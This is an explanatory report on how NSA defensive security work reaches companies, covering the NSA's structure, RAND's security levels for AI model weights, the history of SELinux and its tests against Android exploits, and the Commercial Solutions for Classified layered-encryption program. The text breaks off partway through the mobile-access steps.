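# How NSA defensive security research reaches private industry, and what frontier AI companies can get from it

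## The NSA's defensive work and the ways it reaches companies

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US intelligence agency within the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret computer systems. Its protective work produces code, technical specifications, people with rare skills, and warnings about foreign hackers. For more than two decades, some of this has reached private companies, with much of it going to firms that sell operating systems, network equipment or weapons. More recently, frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have become possible recipients too. Their models are worth stealing, and the likely thieves include foreign intelligence services, which the NSA knows better than any company does.

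### Two missions in one agency

The NSA describes itself as the government's leader in cryptology, the making and breaking of codes, and divides this work into two missions, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. Signals intelligence is drawn from the communications systems, radars and weapons systems of foreign targets. The NSA says it limits this mission to foreign powers, organizations and persons and to international terrorists. The cybersecurity mission aims to keep foreign services out of American systems.

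Each mission helps the other. People who break into foreign networks learn which defenses fail, and people who defend American networks see how foreign services attack. The missions conflict whenever the agency finds a flaw in a product that both Americans and foreign targets use, because fixing it protects the Americans but also closes a way into the targets' systems.

The NSA's first responsibility is to defend national security systems, the government computer systems that handle classified information or are critical to military or intelligence work. The statutory definition, given in the glossary entry *national security system* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, covers systems used for intelligence, military command and control, and cryptologic work related to national security, as well as equipment that is part of a weapon. It includes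 systems that a contractor runs on a government agency's behalf, but not a cluster on which a company trains a commercial model for its own use, even if the model is very valuable.

The NSA may also directly serve the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the US military. It offers free cybersecurity services to any company that has a Defense Department contract or access to the department's non-public information.

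The NSA's director is also the National Manager for national security systems. A June 2026 presidential memorandum, *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems*, sets out the duties of this role and replaces directives from 1990 and 2022. The director supplies cryptographic keys, sets minimum requirements for cryptography, approves products, runs a center that evaluates and certifies the security of these systems, sponsors research and distributes information on threats. In an emergency, the director can order another agency to protect a system. The memorandum allows but does not require the National Manager to work with the private sector and academia to carry out these duties. Help for a company therefore needs some connection to protecting government systems.

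Research and operations have been in different parts of the agency. The Research Directorate works for both missions, and in 2019 the NSA called it the largest in-house research organization in the intelligence community. That year, the NSA moved defensive operations to a new Cybersecurity Directorate. The agency had run a cyberdefense organization for decades, but according to PubKGroup's *NSA Activates Cybersecurity Directorate to Protect Weapons, Industrial Base*, the new directorate brought together people working on threat detection, cyberdefense and future technologies. The agency's main office for dealing with companies is the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. It also has an office for AI security, the Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which the NSA (2026) now calls the Super Intelligence Security Center.

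This structure is changing. Citing anonymous sources, Matishak reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (September 2026) that the agency would replace its directorates with five centers, for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. All five would be fully working by January 2027. Nobody could yet tell him what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. By November the agency was recruiting again while it set up the new centers, according to Intelligence Online's *En parallèle de sa réorganisation, la NSA relance ses embauches* (2026).

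### Classified information, clearance and need-to-know

Classified information is information the government has formally designated as secret because its release could harm national security. Its three levels are based on the expected harm: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Some intelligence, called sensitive compartmented information, has further restrictions because it could expose the sources and methods behind it.

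A personnel clearance is a government finding that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. A company needs its own finding, called a facility clearance, before it may hold or use such information. A cleared person must also have a need-to-know, which means an official has judged that the person requires the particular information for an authorized government purpose. A security engineer at an AI company can therefore hold a Top Secret clearance and still have no right to read a report on the hackers attacking that company.

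### Five kinds of know-how

How far the NSA's defensive know-how spreads depends largely on whether someone can write it down completely and what the agency gives up by releasing it.

The NSA's defensive work reaches companies most easily as code and designs. In 2000 NSA researchers released Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), a set of security additions to the Linux operating system, as open-source code. Anyone could download, read, test and change it without a clearance or a contract. The agency gave up little by releasing it, because a method of securing an operating system reveals nothing about whom the NSA is spying on. Most of the burden falls on the company that adopts such code, which has to fit it into a product and keep it working.

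The NSA shares requirements and specifications almost as freely, because suppliers cannot meet a rule they have not seen. Its rules on cryptography for national security systems are an example. In September 2026 the NSA (2026) announced new measures to protect those systems against quantum computers, and vendors that want the government's business will have to follow them. Companies outside the government market can use published requirements too. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI companies, adopts the NSA's "Rule of Two", under which traffic between facilities passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers. It also adopts an NSA specification for the shielded enclosures that hold sensitive equipment. But specifications often leave out the reasoning behind them. If a requirement rests on classified knowledge of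 some attack, a company that finds it expensive has no good way to judge whether a cheaper substitute would do.

Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking and what methods and tools they use. In October 2026 the NSA (2026) joined the FBI and others in publishing an advisory on hackers linked to the Chinese government, who were combining automated and hands-on techniques to reach sensitive data. Such intelligence is easy to write down but risky to release, because a detailed report may show that the NSA can read a particular foreign network, and a target that realizes this will shut the agency out. Officials therefore sanitize the report, rewriting it to hide sources and methods. This takes time and can remove the details a defender most wants.

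A warning has to reach a company quickly to stop an intrusion in progress. Paul Nakasone, who directed the NSA from 2018 to 2024, has cited figures from the security company CrowdStrike on how long intruders take to spread through a network after first breaking in. The time fell from hours in 2018 to an average of 29 minutes in 2025 (Otto 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'*). A warning that arrives weeks late can still help a company find an old intrusion.

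The NSA can describe a specific flaw in a short message, but this can be the hardest kind of knowledge for it to share. In January 2020, Microsoft fixed a flaw, found and reported by the NSA, in how Windows checks digital certificates. That disclosure protected every user who installed the update. But a flaw is useful for spying only until it is fixed, so the agency permanently gives up that use when it discloses one. The government decides which flaws to disclose through the vulnerabilities equities process, and companies can receive only those it releases.

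Practical skill includes knowing how to recognize a patient intruder and which odd signals in a network deserve a week's work. Very little of it can be written down, so it moves mainly when people change jobs. Nakasone now sits on OpenAI's board, and Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director, contributed to the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. Senior figures like these bring judgment and contacts, but they don't replace the engineers who did the daily work. All of them must still keep classified information secret, so a company gets their habits and instincts without many of the facts behind them. The government may lose these skills when people leave for companies. In Otto's account, Nakasone described agencies competing with companies for technical staff, at a time when 13.5 percent of the national security workforce could retire immediately.

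### Model weights and RAND's five security levels

Frontier AI companies most need to keep their model weights from foreign states. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and they are stored as files, so anyone who copies the files has the model. RAND, a US research organization, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why this makes weights an attractive target. Training had reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. A thief pays only the running cost and can use the model without the company's restrictions or monitoring.

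Weights run to terabytes, and few uses require anyone to read the whole file, so a company can protect them more easily by keeping them in a small number of places and monitoring what leaves. A follow-up RAND report notes that the research ideas behind a model are far harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

A foreign state has motives beyond saving money. Thiergart and colleagues are thinking mainly of a company close to automating AI research, whose models could speed up the development of their own successors. States would then have strong reasons to acquire such a model, or to stop a rival from having it. Demand for American models is already visible. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites an April 2026 White House finding that entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill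 them. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which doesn't require stealing weights, so the finding is only weak evidence about break-ins.

RAND's 2024 report also introduced the scale that people in the field now use to describe protection against theft. Its researchers drew on interviews with experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, catalogued 38 methods of attack, and defined five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateurs. SL2 is for professional hackers making moderate-effort, opportunistic attempts. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, which can each mount more than a hundred a year. SL5 is for the few top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND listed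 measures for each level as benchmarks and did not claim that the lists were a complete standard. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. RAND's requirements for each level show where a company would need that help. At SL4 it needs security staff with direct experience with state attackers, and testers who have dealt with intelligence agencies. At SL5 it needs protection equivalent to what the government requires for Top Secret compartmented information.

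Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard to try to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand skilled people, several years and up to a billion dollars. They propose vetting staff in a way that imitates government clearances as closely as they think a private company can, but they leave open whether this would be good enough without government involvement.

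Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, likewise conclude that AI companies face threats from states that no company can meet alone. They consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked better sharing of threat and incident information second in importance among all priorities. The paper recommends, among other mechanisms, that the government give AI companies classified threat intelligence. Several of its authors work for firms that sell AI security services, and they disclose that some of their recommendations could enlarge those firms' markets, though intelligence sharing is not among the examples they list.

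### The four main routes

Specific flaws usually go straight to the vendor, and skill moves through hiring. For the other kinds of know-how, four arrangements matter most.

- SELinux put NSA research into open-source code, which gives Linux mandatory access control, a system of centrally set access rules that users and programs cannot override.
- Commercial Solutions for Classified works through purchasing, as the NSA publishes designs called capability packages for protecting classified data with layered commercial products, and vendors build products to fit them.
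- The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center passes threat intelligence and free security services to defense contractors, and works with other companies on threats they have in common.
- The Enduring Security Framework is a public-private working group, designed to let company executives and engineers study serious threats alongside officials from the NSA and other agencies, with classified material where they have the clearances for it.

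## How SELinux moved from NSA research into commercial operating systems

SELinux, which enforces centrally set rules on each program on a Linux machine, came out of NSA research that began in the 1980s. Linux is an operating system whose source code anyone may read, change and redistribute, and it runs much of the world's servers. Its developers accepted SELinux into the standard kernel, the core of the operating system, in August 2003. Red Hat, which sells Linux to businesses, soon built SELinux into a commercial product. Google built Android on Linux, and anyone who buys an Android phone today gets SELinux without dealing with the NSA.

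### Why ordinary permissions fail

On an ordinary Linux system, each file has an owner who decides which other users may read, change or run it. This is called discretionary access control. The kernel checks which user a program is running for, but not the program's purpose or whether anyone should trust it, so a program starts with every permission its user has. Loscocco and Smalley (2001), in *Integrating Flexible Support for Security Policies into the Linux Operating System*, argued that such a system offers no protection against malicious software. An attacker who takes over someone's web browser can read that person's mail and private keys, because the person can read them.

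System services are a bigger problem. Many need a special privilege, such as permission to mount disks, and traditionally get it by running as root, the administrator account that bypasses almost all permission checks. An attacker who exploits a flaw in any one of these services can take control of the whole machine.

Mandatory access control takes the decision about who can access a file away from its owner. Its older forms followed the military's classification levels. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) describes how a process labeled Secret could read an Unclassified file but not write to one, so a tricked program could not copy secrets to a lower level. Such levels are little use to a company that wants to stop its web server from altering its payroll software, because neither is classified. The NSA wanted one mechanism that could enforce many policies.

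### Type enforcement and the Flask design

SELinux's main mechanism is type enforcement. W. E. Boebert, who devised it with R. Y. Kain in the 1980s, described it as a large table in Linux Journal's *Some Thoughts on the Occasion of the NSA Linux Release*. The system gives every process a label called a domain and every file or other object a label called a type. The table has a row for each domain and a column for each type, and each cell lists the operations that processes in that domain may perform on objects of that type. These limits apply even to processes running as root. Thousands of files can share one type, so the table stays a workable size.

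In practice, policy authors write the table as a list of rules. Smalley (2014), in *Security Enhancements (SE) for Android*, gives the general form:

`allow domain type:class { permissions };`

The class is the kind of object, such as a file, a directory or a process. If no rule allows an action, the system forbids it.

The NSA and its partners also had to decide where in an operating system to put these rules. *The Flask Security Architecture* (Spencer, Smalley and colleagues, 1999) describes the design they chose, called Flask. A separate security server holds the policy and decides what to allow, and the parts of the system that manage files, processes and network connections, called object managers, enforce its decisions. When a process tries to open a file, the file system code sends the security server the requested operation and the labels of the process and the file, and the server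 returns a decision. Object managers never interpret the labels, so an organization can replace its whole policy, even with one that uses a different kind of label, without changing the file system code.

Querying the security server about every action would be slow, so Flask caches recent decisions. SELinux resolves most checks from this cache without an extra function call, according to Loscocco and Smalley.

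The cache made the old problem of revoking permissions more pressing. Traditional Unix systems check whether a program may write to a file only when the program opens it, so a program that already has the file open can keep writing after an administrator withdraws permission. Under Flask, when the policy changes, the cache discards outdated decisions and notifies any object manager still relying on one. SELinux also rechecks permissions on each read and write. The 2001 version still could not withdraw access to parts of a file that a program had already mapped into its memory.

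### A hijacked web server

Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in a web server and gains control of a process running as root. The attacker wants `/etc/shadow`, the file where Linux stores its users' scrambled passwords. In the standard SELinux policy for Linux servers, the Apache web server runs in the domain `httpd_t`, ordinary web pages have the type `httpd_sys_content_t`, and the password file has a type of its own, `shadow_t`. The rule that lets the server do its job looks like this, slightly shortened:

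`allow httpd_t httpd_sys_content_t:file { getattr open read };`

The attempt on the password file then goes as follows.

1. The hijacked process asks the kernel to open `/etc/shadow` for reading.
2. The kernel makes the ordinary permission check, which the process passes because it is running as root.
3. The kernel then asks SELinux whether `httpd_t` may read a file of type `shadow_t`, and SELinux looks in its cache.
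4. If the cache has no answer, the security server consults the policy and finds no rule that grants this permission.
5. The kernel returns a "permission denied" error to the process and normally logs the refusal.

The attacker still controls the web server and can read any data the server needs to do its job, which on many sites includes the customer database.

Smalley's slides include a refusal of this kind from a Nexus 5 phone. A network service in the domain `netmgrd` had tried to run the phone's command shell, whose type is `shell_exec`. If the phone's developers decided the service needed the shell, they could permit it with one line, `allow netmgrd shell_exec:file rx_file_perms;`. The last term is shorthand for a set of permissions to read and run a file.

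### From LOCK to a Linux prototype

Type enforcement first ran in the Logical Coprocessing Kernel (LOCK). The National Computer Security Center, then part of the NSA, started the project to build an operating system of the highest security grade, which required mathematical specifications and proofs. Honeywell won the contract in 1987. Two years later it left the computer business and spun off the LOCK team, which became Secure Computing Corporation. By Smith's account, development cost about $23 million through 1992, and the mathematical work added 58 percent to the cost of developing the security-critical software. Earlier systems of this grade had found almost no buyers outside defense.

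Turning LOCK into the Standard Mail Guard, which passes email between military and government networks of different classification levels, took about another $9 million. Secure Computing also used the technology in Sidewinder, a commercial internet firewall. Secure Computing's Tom Haigh said in *Linux Security Interviews Secure Computing* that a firewall was a natural next step for a team that had been building a guard between networks. Type enforcement therefore reached the commercial market years before SELinux, but only inside one contractor's product.

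NSA and Secure Computing researchers next built two prototypes, DTMach and DTOS, on a research kernel called Mach. *Providing Policy Control Over Object Operations in a Mach Based System*, by Secure Computing's Minear (1995), describes a prototype of this kind that already separated policy decisions from enforcement. But DTOS did not handle policy changes well while the system was running. To fix this, the two partners worked with University of Utah researchers, who had an experimental operating system called Fluke. The improved design was called Flask. Researchers from all three institutions wrote the 1999 paper. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, funded them through Army and Air Force agreements, as did the Maryland Procurement Office, the name under which the NSA signs many of its research contracts.

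Fluke proved the design but was too specialized for everyday use. At the time, government agencies that needed a secure system often ordered a special "trusted" edition of a commercial Unix. Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat recalls that these editions were very expensive to produce, and that vendors passed the cost on to a few customers. With Linux, the NSA could put its design into an operating system that people already used.

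In January 2000, the NSA hired Secure Computing to develop a secure Linux, according to BetaNews' *NSA Awards Secure Linux Contract* (2000). NSA researchers did much of the kernel work. According to the NSA's *National Security Agency Shares Security Enhancements to LINUX* (2001), they built the architecture into the kernel's major subsystems, with refinements from NAI Labs, the research arm of a security software company. NAI Labs, Secure Computing and MITRE, a nonprofit government contractor, helped write policies and utilities.

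The NSA released the SELinux code on December 22, 2000 under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone use and change the code but requires people who distribute modified versions to offer their source code on the same terms. The agency called SELinux a prototype that was not a complete security solution, and said it wanted to work with Linux developers toward including it in the standard system. In April 2001, NAI Labs announced a two-year, $1.2 million contract from the NSA to continue the work, according to Help Net Security's *PGP Security's NAI Labs Partner With National Security Agency*.

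### Torvalds asks for a modular interface

Outsiders could now use SELinux, but they had to apply the NSA's changes to their own copy of the kernel and reapply them for each new version. To reach ordinary users, SELinux had to be in the standard kernel, which meant persuading Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who has the final say on what goes in.

The NSA presented SELinux at a meeting of kernel developers in March 2001. Several other groups had their own security designs, and each maintained a separate set of kernel changes. *Linux Security Modules*, by Smalley, Fraser and Vance, recounts that Torvalds responded by describing a general framework he would be willing to consider, one that would let people plug in any security model they liked. WireX, a Linux security company, started a project to build it.

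The result, Linux Security Modules (LSM), adds hooks and blank fields to the kernel. At each hook, the kernel pauses before a sensitive operation and calls a function in the installed security module. The blank fields are attached to processes, files and other objects, and a module can store its labels in them. LSM provides no extra security by itself. Wright, Cowan and colleagues, who described the framework in *Linux Security Modules* (2002), worked for WireX, Intercode, NAI Labs and IBM, so by this stage several companies were putting their own staff into a project that had begun with an NSA presentation.

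A patent dispute nearly kept SELinux out of commercial operating systems. Secure Computing held patents on type enforcement, even though the technique had grown out of government contracts. In June 2002 LWN, a Linux news site, reported that an earlier promise of unrestricted use for the open-source community had disappeared from the company's website. A Secure Computing employee had also written to the LSM developers that the company still held the rights to all commercial use. A company like Red Hat could hardly ship SELinux on those terms. Secure Computing then published its *SELinux Statement of Assurance*, promising, with some limitations, not to assert three named patents against any use of SELinux that complied with the GPL. LWN's *A 'Statement of Assurance' on SELinux patents* quoted the company as calling this an exception to its usual policy of enforcing its rights. Smalley (2005)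 told kernel developers in February 2005 that the patents appeared to have expired.

The code entered the kernel in stages. The first LSM hooks went into the development kernel in the summer of 2002, according to the NSA's project log (2008). Meanwhile, the SELinux team reworked its code to meet the kernel developers' objections. The original version stored each file's label number in an unused part of the disk format, which would have required changes to every type of file system. Red Hat's *Brief Background and History of SELinux* explains that the kernel's developers would not have accepted this, so the team moved the labels into extended attributes, a general facility for attaching information to files.

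In July 2003 Smalley submitted the finished module to the kernel's public mailing list in *[PATCH] Add SELinux module to 2.6.0-test1*. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a kernel developer, asked for changes to the comment layout but otherwise liked the coding style. The test version of kernel 2.6 released the next month included the module.

### Red Hat and Android

Adding SELinux to the kernel didn't guarantee that anyone would turn it on. Somebody still had to write policies for hundreds of programs and deal with the complaints when those programs broke. Red Hat took on much of this work, first in Fedora, its free distribution, and then in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, released in 2005. Jackson (2008) reported in *Government Computer News* that version 4 used SELinux to protect 15 applications and version 5 more than 200. Engineers at IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Tresys and Trusted Computer Solutions also contributed.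 Daniel Walsh, who led Red Hat's SELinux team, told Jackson that no operating system company could have managed the technology without an open-source community around it.

NSA researchers also began the later work of bringing SELinux to Android. They wanted government staff to be able to use ordinary commercial phones, and Android was open source and very widely used. *Security Enhanced (SE) Android* (Smalley and Craig, 2013) describes what they had to change. Android had its own channel for communication between apps, which SELinux had never controlled, so they added new hooks to it. Android also starts each app by copying a running process, so SELinux could not rely on its normal method of changing a process's domain when the process runs a new program. The existing policy for Linux servers was too large for a phone and assumed different system software, so they wrote a small one from scratch.

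The NSA released its Android version of SELinux on January 6, 2012. Google invited the team to submit the code three days later, and Samsung began collaborating that March. According to Smalley, Samsung's Galaxy S4 shipped with SELinux in April 2013, but only in permissive mode, which logs forbidden actions without blocking them. Android 4.3 took the same approach. Android 4.4, released that October, was the first to enforce the rules, but only for four system services. On a Nexus 5, those were the only four of 48 domains that SELinux both confined and enforced. A few months later, it did so for 43 of 61 domains in Android's development code.

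This gradual approach was possible because SELinux can enforce policy for one domain while only logging violations for another. Developers could watch a service's log for weeks and correct its policy before enforcing it.

### Which attacks it contains

Smalley and Craig ran the best documented tests, using published Android attacks. Seven of the attacks were root exploits, programs that give an ordinary app or user full control of a phone.

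| Exploit | Weakness it used | Result with SELinux |
|---|---|---|
| GingerBreak | A storage service trusted messages from ordinary apps | Blocked at several points |
| Exploid | A device-management service made the same mistake | Blocked in at least two ways |
| Zimperlich | The app launcher ignored a failure to give up root | App ran as root but without root's powers |
| RageAgainstTheCage | The debugging service ignored a similar failure | Root shell opened but stayed confined |
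| KillingInTheNameOf | Apps could make shared system settings writable | Blocked |
| psneuter | Apps could make the same settings unreadable | Tampering worked, but the resulting shell stayed confined |
| Mempodroid | A kernel flaw let a privileged program overwrite its own memory | Blocked, after the authors wrote a policy for that program |

GingerBreak had already appeared in real malware. Smalley and Craig tested it by removing one defense at a time. The policy first stopped the exploit from collecting information about its target. When they allowed that, the policy blocked the kind of connection the exploit needed to reach the flawed code. When they allowed that too, the policy stopped the storage service from running the attacker's program. Once they had allowed every step, the exploit got a root shell, but that shell had no more privileges under SELinux than the shell it started from.

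They also looked at Skype, the Opera browser and Lookout's security app, which had all carelessly left private files open to every other app on the phone. Their policy gave each app's files a separate label, so other apps could not read them even if the ordinary file permissions allowed it.

The tests are somewhat credible because the researchers wrote their initial policy before reading about any of these attacks. But they were testing their own system, against exploits written without SELinux in mind. A determined attacker would study the policy and look for a way around it.

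Smalley and Craig write that SELinux cannot block anything the policy allows, and that it does not help against a compromised radio chip or network card with its own access to the phone's memory. Most importantly, SELinux is part of the kernel, so an attacker who takes control of the kernel can usually defeat it. In a few of their tests, SELinux made a kernel flaw unreachable or harmless, but they say this is not true of most kernel flaws. SELinux can also have flaws of its own, and the NSA's log for March 2006 records the repair of one.

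### What it costs to run

SELinux has had little effect on speed. In the developers' tests of the 2001 prototype, compiling the Linux kernel took 11 minutes 15 seconds with SELinux and 11 minutes 14 seconds without it, and a web server handled almost exactly the same traffic. Some very short operations slowed down more. For example, reading or writing a single byte took a third longer. On Android 4.2, SELinux added between 136 and 168 kilobytes to each of the three system images Smalley and Craig measured, the largest of which was about 194 megabytes.

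Writing SELinux policy has taken a lot of work. The sample policy for the 2001 prototype needed six lines of rules to let an administrator run the program that loads extra modules into the kernel. Peter Loscocco of the NSA told Jackson that adding the checks to a kernel is a fairly small job, even in a big operating system, and that making the controls meet a particular set of security goals is a much bigger one. Boebert had warned Linux developers against trying to build a general-purpose system that would secure every application automatically. He recommended using type enforcement to lock down machines with one job, such as mail servers.

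When a policy is wrong, SELinux blocks something legitimate and a program fails, perhaps with an error that doesn't mention SELinux. An administrator under pressure can put the whole machine into permissive mode with a single command, and the program works again. Walsh said in 2008, "We would love it if all our customers used SELinux," which suggests that a fair number of them didn't.

Others weaken the policy without noticing. A tool called audit2allow turns logged refusals into rules that would permit the same actions in future, including any attacks in the log. Smalley's slides warn developers in capital letters not to add those rules blindly.

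Android users largely don't have this choice, because Google and the phone makers write the policy and owners never see it. The policy contains "neverallow" statements, which make the build fail if a manufacturer adds a rule that Google considers dangerous. In one of Smalley's examples, a rule would have given the phone's modem service access to every raw disk partition, and the build rejected it. The developers then gave the modem's own partitions a separate type and granted the service access only to those. A few engineers spend time fixing such mistakes before the phone ships, so millions of owners aren't tempted to turn the protection off.

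### Why the transfer worked

Because the research was unclassified, the researchers could publish the design at ordinary computer science conferences and work on it with a university. Anyone could read the code and look for weaknesses, which was especially important because it came from a spy agency. The GPL let companies build on the code without negotiating with the NSA, although they could only be comfortable doing so after Secure Computing made its promise about the patents.

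Torvalds's request for a modular interface delayed SELinux, which was merged more than two years after his remarks. But the interface also gave SELinux a place in the kernel that did not depend on the NSA. Other groups could use the same hooks, and kernel developers reviewed the code and had a reason to keep the interface working.

Red Hat had government customers who wanted the protection SELinux offered, and it could pay engineers to make SELinux usable for everyone else. The NSA also benefited. Intelligence analysts had needed a separate computer for each classification level, and Jackson wrote in 2008 that a single console that could cost $500 or less would soon replace those computers.

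Sun Microsystems' experience suggests how much a committed distributor matters. In 2008 Sun began adding Flask to its Solaris operating system, with the NSA's help and on very generous license terms. Bill Vass, who ran Sun's federal business, said in *Sun Set to Bring NSA Tech to Solaris* (2008) that he would have done it three or four years earlier if he had been in charge, and blamed internal politics for the delay. The work relied on the OpenSolaris community, but Oracle bought Sun in 2010 and shut OpenSolaris down that year. Loscocco thought Microsoft could have put the same design into Windows, and told Jackson, "It would just take the will to do it." Sun and Microsoft had the same free access to the research as Red Hat.

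The NSA also kept the same people on the project for a long time. Stephen Smalley co-wrote the Flask paper at the NSA in 1999, worked on SELinux and LSM at NAI Labs in 2001 and 2002, and was back at the NSA by 2005. He was still there when Android adopted SELinux. Companies could therefore ask questions of someone who had helped design the technology.

Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 came out about 18 years after the LOCK contract, and Android first enforced an SELinux policy 13 years after the NSA released SELinux.

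### Other releases and licensed patents

Other NSA software has spread faster than SELinux because it was easier to adopt. Ghidra, which the agency released in March 2019, turns a compiled program back into something close to readable source code, so analysts can work out what malware does or look for flaws in a product. Because it was a finished tool that NSA staff already used, a security researcher could download it and start work the same afternoon, without anyone having to change an operating system first.

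Accumulo is more like SELinux. NSA engineers began building this database for very large collections of data in 2008, using a design that Google had published. In 2011 the agency gave it to the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that oversees open-source projects. Every value in an Accumulo database can have its own access label, such as `secret&(medical|audit)`. The database omits a value with that label from search results unless the reader has the "secret" authorization and at least one of the other two, so two people can get different results from the same search. Former NSA employees founded Sqrrl to build products on Accumulo, and Amazon bought the company in 2018.

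The NSA also patents inventions and licenses them to companies. Federal law allows an agency to give one company exclusive rights, but the agency must first announce its plan and let others object. In its *Notice of Intent to Grant an Exclusive License* (2023), the NSA proposed giving Ad Astra Integrity Measurement Systems an exclusive license to two government-owned patents on checking that a running program has not been altered. Others had about two weeks to object. The NSA had earlier proposed a partially exclusive license to the same patents for another company, Optio Labs.

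The NSA has advertised to companies a tool called the Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer, which addresses SELinux's main weakness by looking for signs of tampering with the kernel itself. The security company Invary says it holds the exclusive license and sells a product that uses the technology. By Invary's description, the product first analyzes a clean copy of the kernel to learn what it should look like. A small program on the protected machine then records the structure of the running kernel, often as a map with several hundred thousand points. A separate computer compares the two, so an attacker who controls the protected machine can't interfere with the comparison. This can reveal an intrusion even if the attacker's method is new.

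Invary also has a cooperative research and development agreement with the NSA's cybersecurity research laboratory, according to Invary's *DoD and IC*. Such an agreement lets a government laboratory contribute staff, equipment and inventions to joint work with a company, but no money. Exclusive rights give a small firm a reason to spend its own money turning a laboratory tool into a product. But other companies then have to buy that product, and can't study and adapt the underlying code the way Red Hat and Google did with SELinux.

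## How the Commercial Solutions for Classified program shapes commercial products

For decades, US government offices could only send classified information over outside networks with a special encryption device, which the NSA calls Type 1. Contractors build Type 1 devices to the agency's requirements, and holders must follow strict rules for storing and tracking them. The well-known TACLANE family, for example, encrypts traffic between classified networks at different sites. Such devices took years to develop, but officials increasingly wanted the phones and laptops already sold to the public.

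Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) is the NSA program that lets agencies protect classified data with ordinary commercial encryption products. An agency must use two layers of encryption, one inside the other, and follow one of the NSA's capability packages. The *Mobility Capability Package* of July 2012, an early design for smartphones, already had two encrypted tunnels.

The NSA describes CSfC as an alternative to Type 1 devices, and it still supports customers whose needs only government equipment can meet. But its policy is to consider CSfC first, so a company that hopes to sell encryption for classified systems has good reason to study the program's rules.

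### Why two layers are better than one

Any commercial encryption product may have undiscovered flaws. The NSA accepts that risk in each of the two layers as long as both are unlikely to fail at once.

If an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of getting through one product in a given year, and the same chance of getting through a second product that fails independently of the first, the chance of getting through both is 1 in 10,000. On this reasoning, an agency can get a hundredfold improvement by buying a second product, which would be extremely hard to achieve by making a single product safer.

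The reasoning depends entirely on independence. Let s be the probability that the attacker finds a flaw the two products share, and q the probability that a given product fails for a reason of its own. The attacker then gets through both layers with probability:

`s + (1 − s) × q²`

If each product's total risk stays at 1 in 100 but a tenth of that risk comes from a shared flaw, then s is 0.001, q is about 0.009, and the attacker gets through both layers about 1 time in 925. That is nearly eleven times the risk with fully independent products. If all the risk comes from shared flaws, the attacker gets through both layers 1 time in 100, and the second layer adds no protection.

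Nobody knows the value of p for a particular product, and foreign intelligence services don't attack at random. They can save flaws in both products until they need them. The NSA's *Mobile Access Capability Package V2.1* (2018) gives a more cautious reason for keeping the components independent: it increases the effort an attacker needs. Two layers also give defenders some time to install fixes. An attacker who knows a flaw in each product loses access to the data as soon as either vendor's fix is installed.

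### How the rules keep the layers independent

The program originally required the two layers to come from different manufacturers. The NSA later relaxed this rule, and a single manufacturer can now supply both if it shows that the products differ enough. It has to document what they have in common, including their encryption hardware, operating systems, software libraries and development teams. The code of the two products must differ significantly. The manufacturer also has to explain how it keeps the risk of tampering in its supply chain no higher than it would be with two vendors. NSA staff then decide whether the evidence is good enough.

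The agency still accepts different manufacturers as a sign that the two layers are independent. This is simple to check but can mislead, because two companies may build on the same open-source library, and a flaw in that library could expose both layers.

Customers must also keep the layers separate during setup. Each end of a tunnel proves its identity with a digital certificate issued by a server called a certificate authority. If one authority issued the certificates for both tunnels, an attacker who took it over could impersonate equipment in both. The NSA's rules on managing encryption keys therefore separate the inner and outer authorities, and the agency tightened this separation in 2022, according to its *Capability Packages* page.

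The two encryption layers share an important risk even when they come from different vendors, because both use algorithms from the same NSA-approved list, the Commercial National Security Algorithm (CNSA) Suite. A large quantum computer could break every method that the older version of the suite offers for agreeing on a secret key. An attacker could record doubly encrypted traffic today and later use such a computer to break both layers by the same method.

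The NSA has a partial remedy that doesn't depend on new algorithms. Customers can load the same secret key into the equipment at both ends in advance, so an eavesdropper can't get the key by breaking the exchange. This works against quantum computers, but someone has to generate the keys, deliver them safely and replace them.

### From a laptop to a classified network

The Mobile Access Capability Package is the NSA's design for reaching a classified network from outside the office. Version 2.8.0 is dated March 27, 2026. Engineers call the outside network black, the network behind the outer layer of encryption gray, and the network that carries unencrypted classified data red.

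An official who opens a classified document on a government laptop in a hotel relies on the following steps, though details vary with the agency's chosen design.

1. The official signs in. Version 2.1 required a one-time password from a separate physical token as a second proof of identity.
2. The laptop sets up an outer tunnel to the agency using IPsec, a standard for encrypting traffic between machines or networks.
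3. Inside that tunnel, the laptop sets up an inner one, using either IPsec or TLS, the standard that protects web connections.
4. The laptop encrypts its request for the inner tunnel, encrypts the result again for the outer tunnel, and sends it over the black network. A government-owned hotspot may relay the traffic but never handles it with a layer missing.
5. At the agency, a gateway removes the outer layer and passes the request to the gray network, where it still has one layer of encryption.
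6. Separate equipment removes the inner layer and passes the request to the red network, which must have the same classification level as the laptop.

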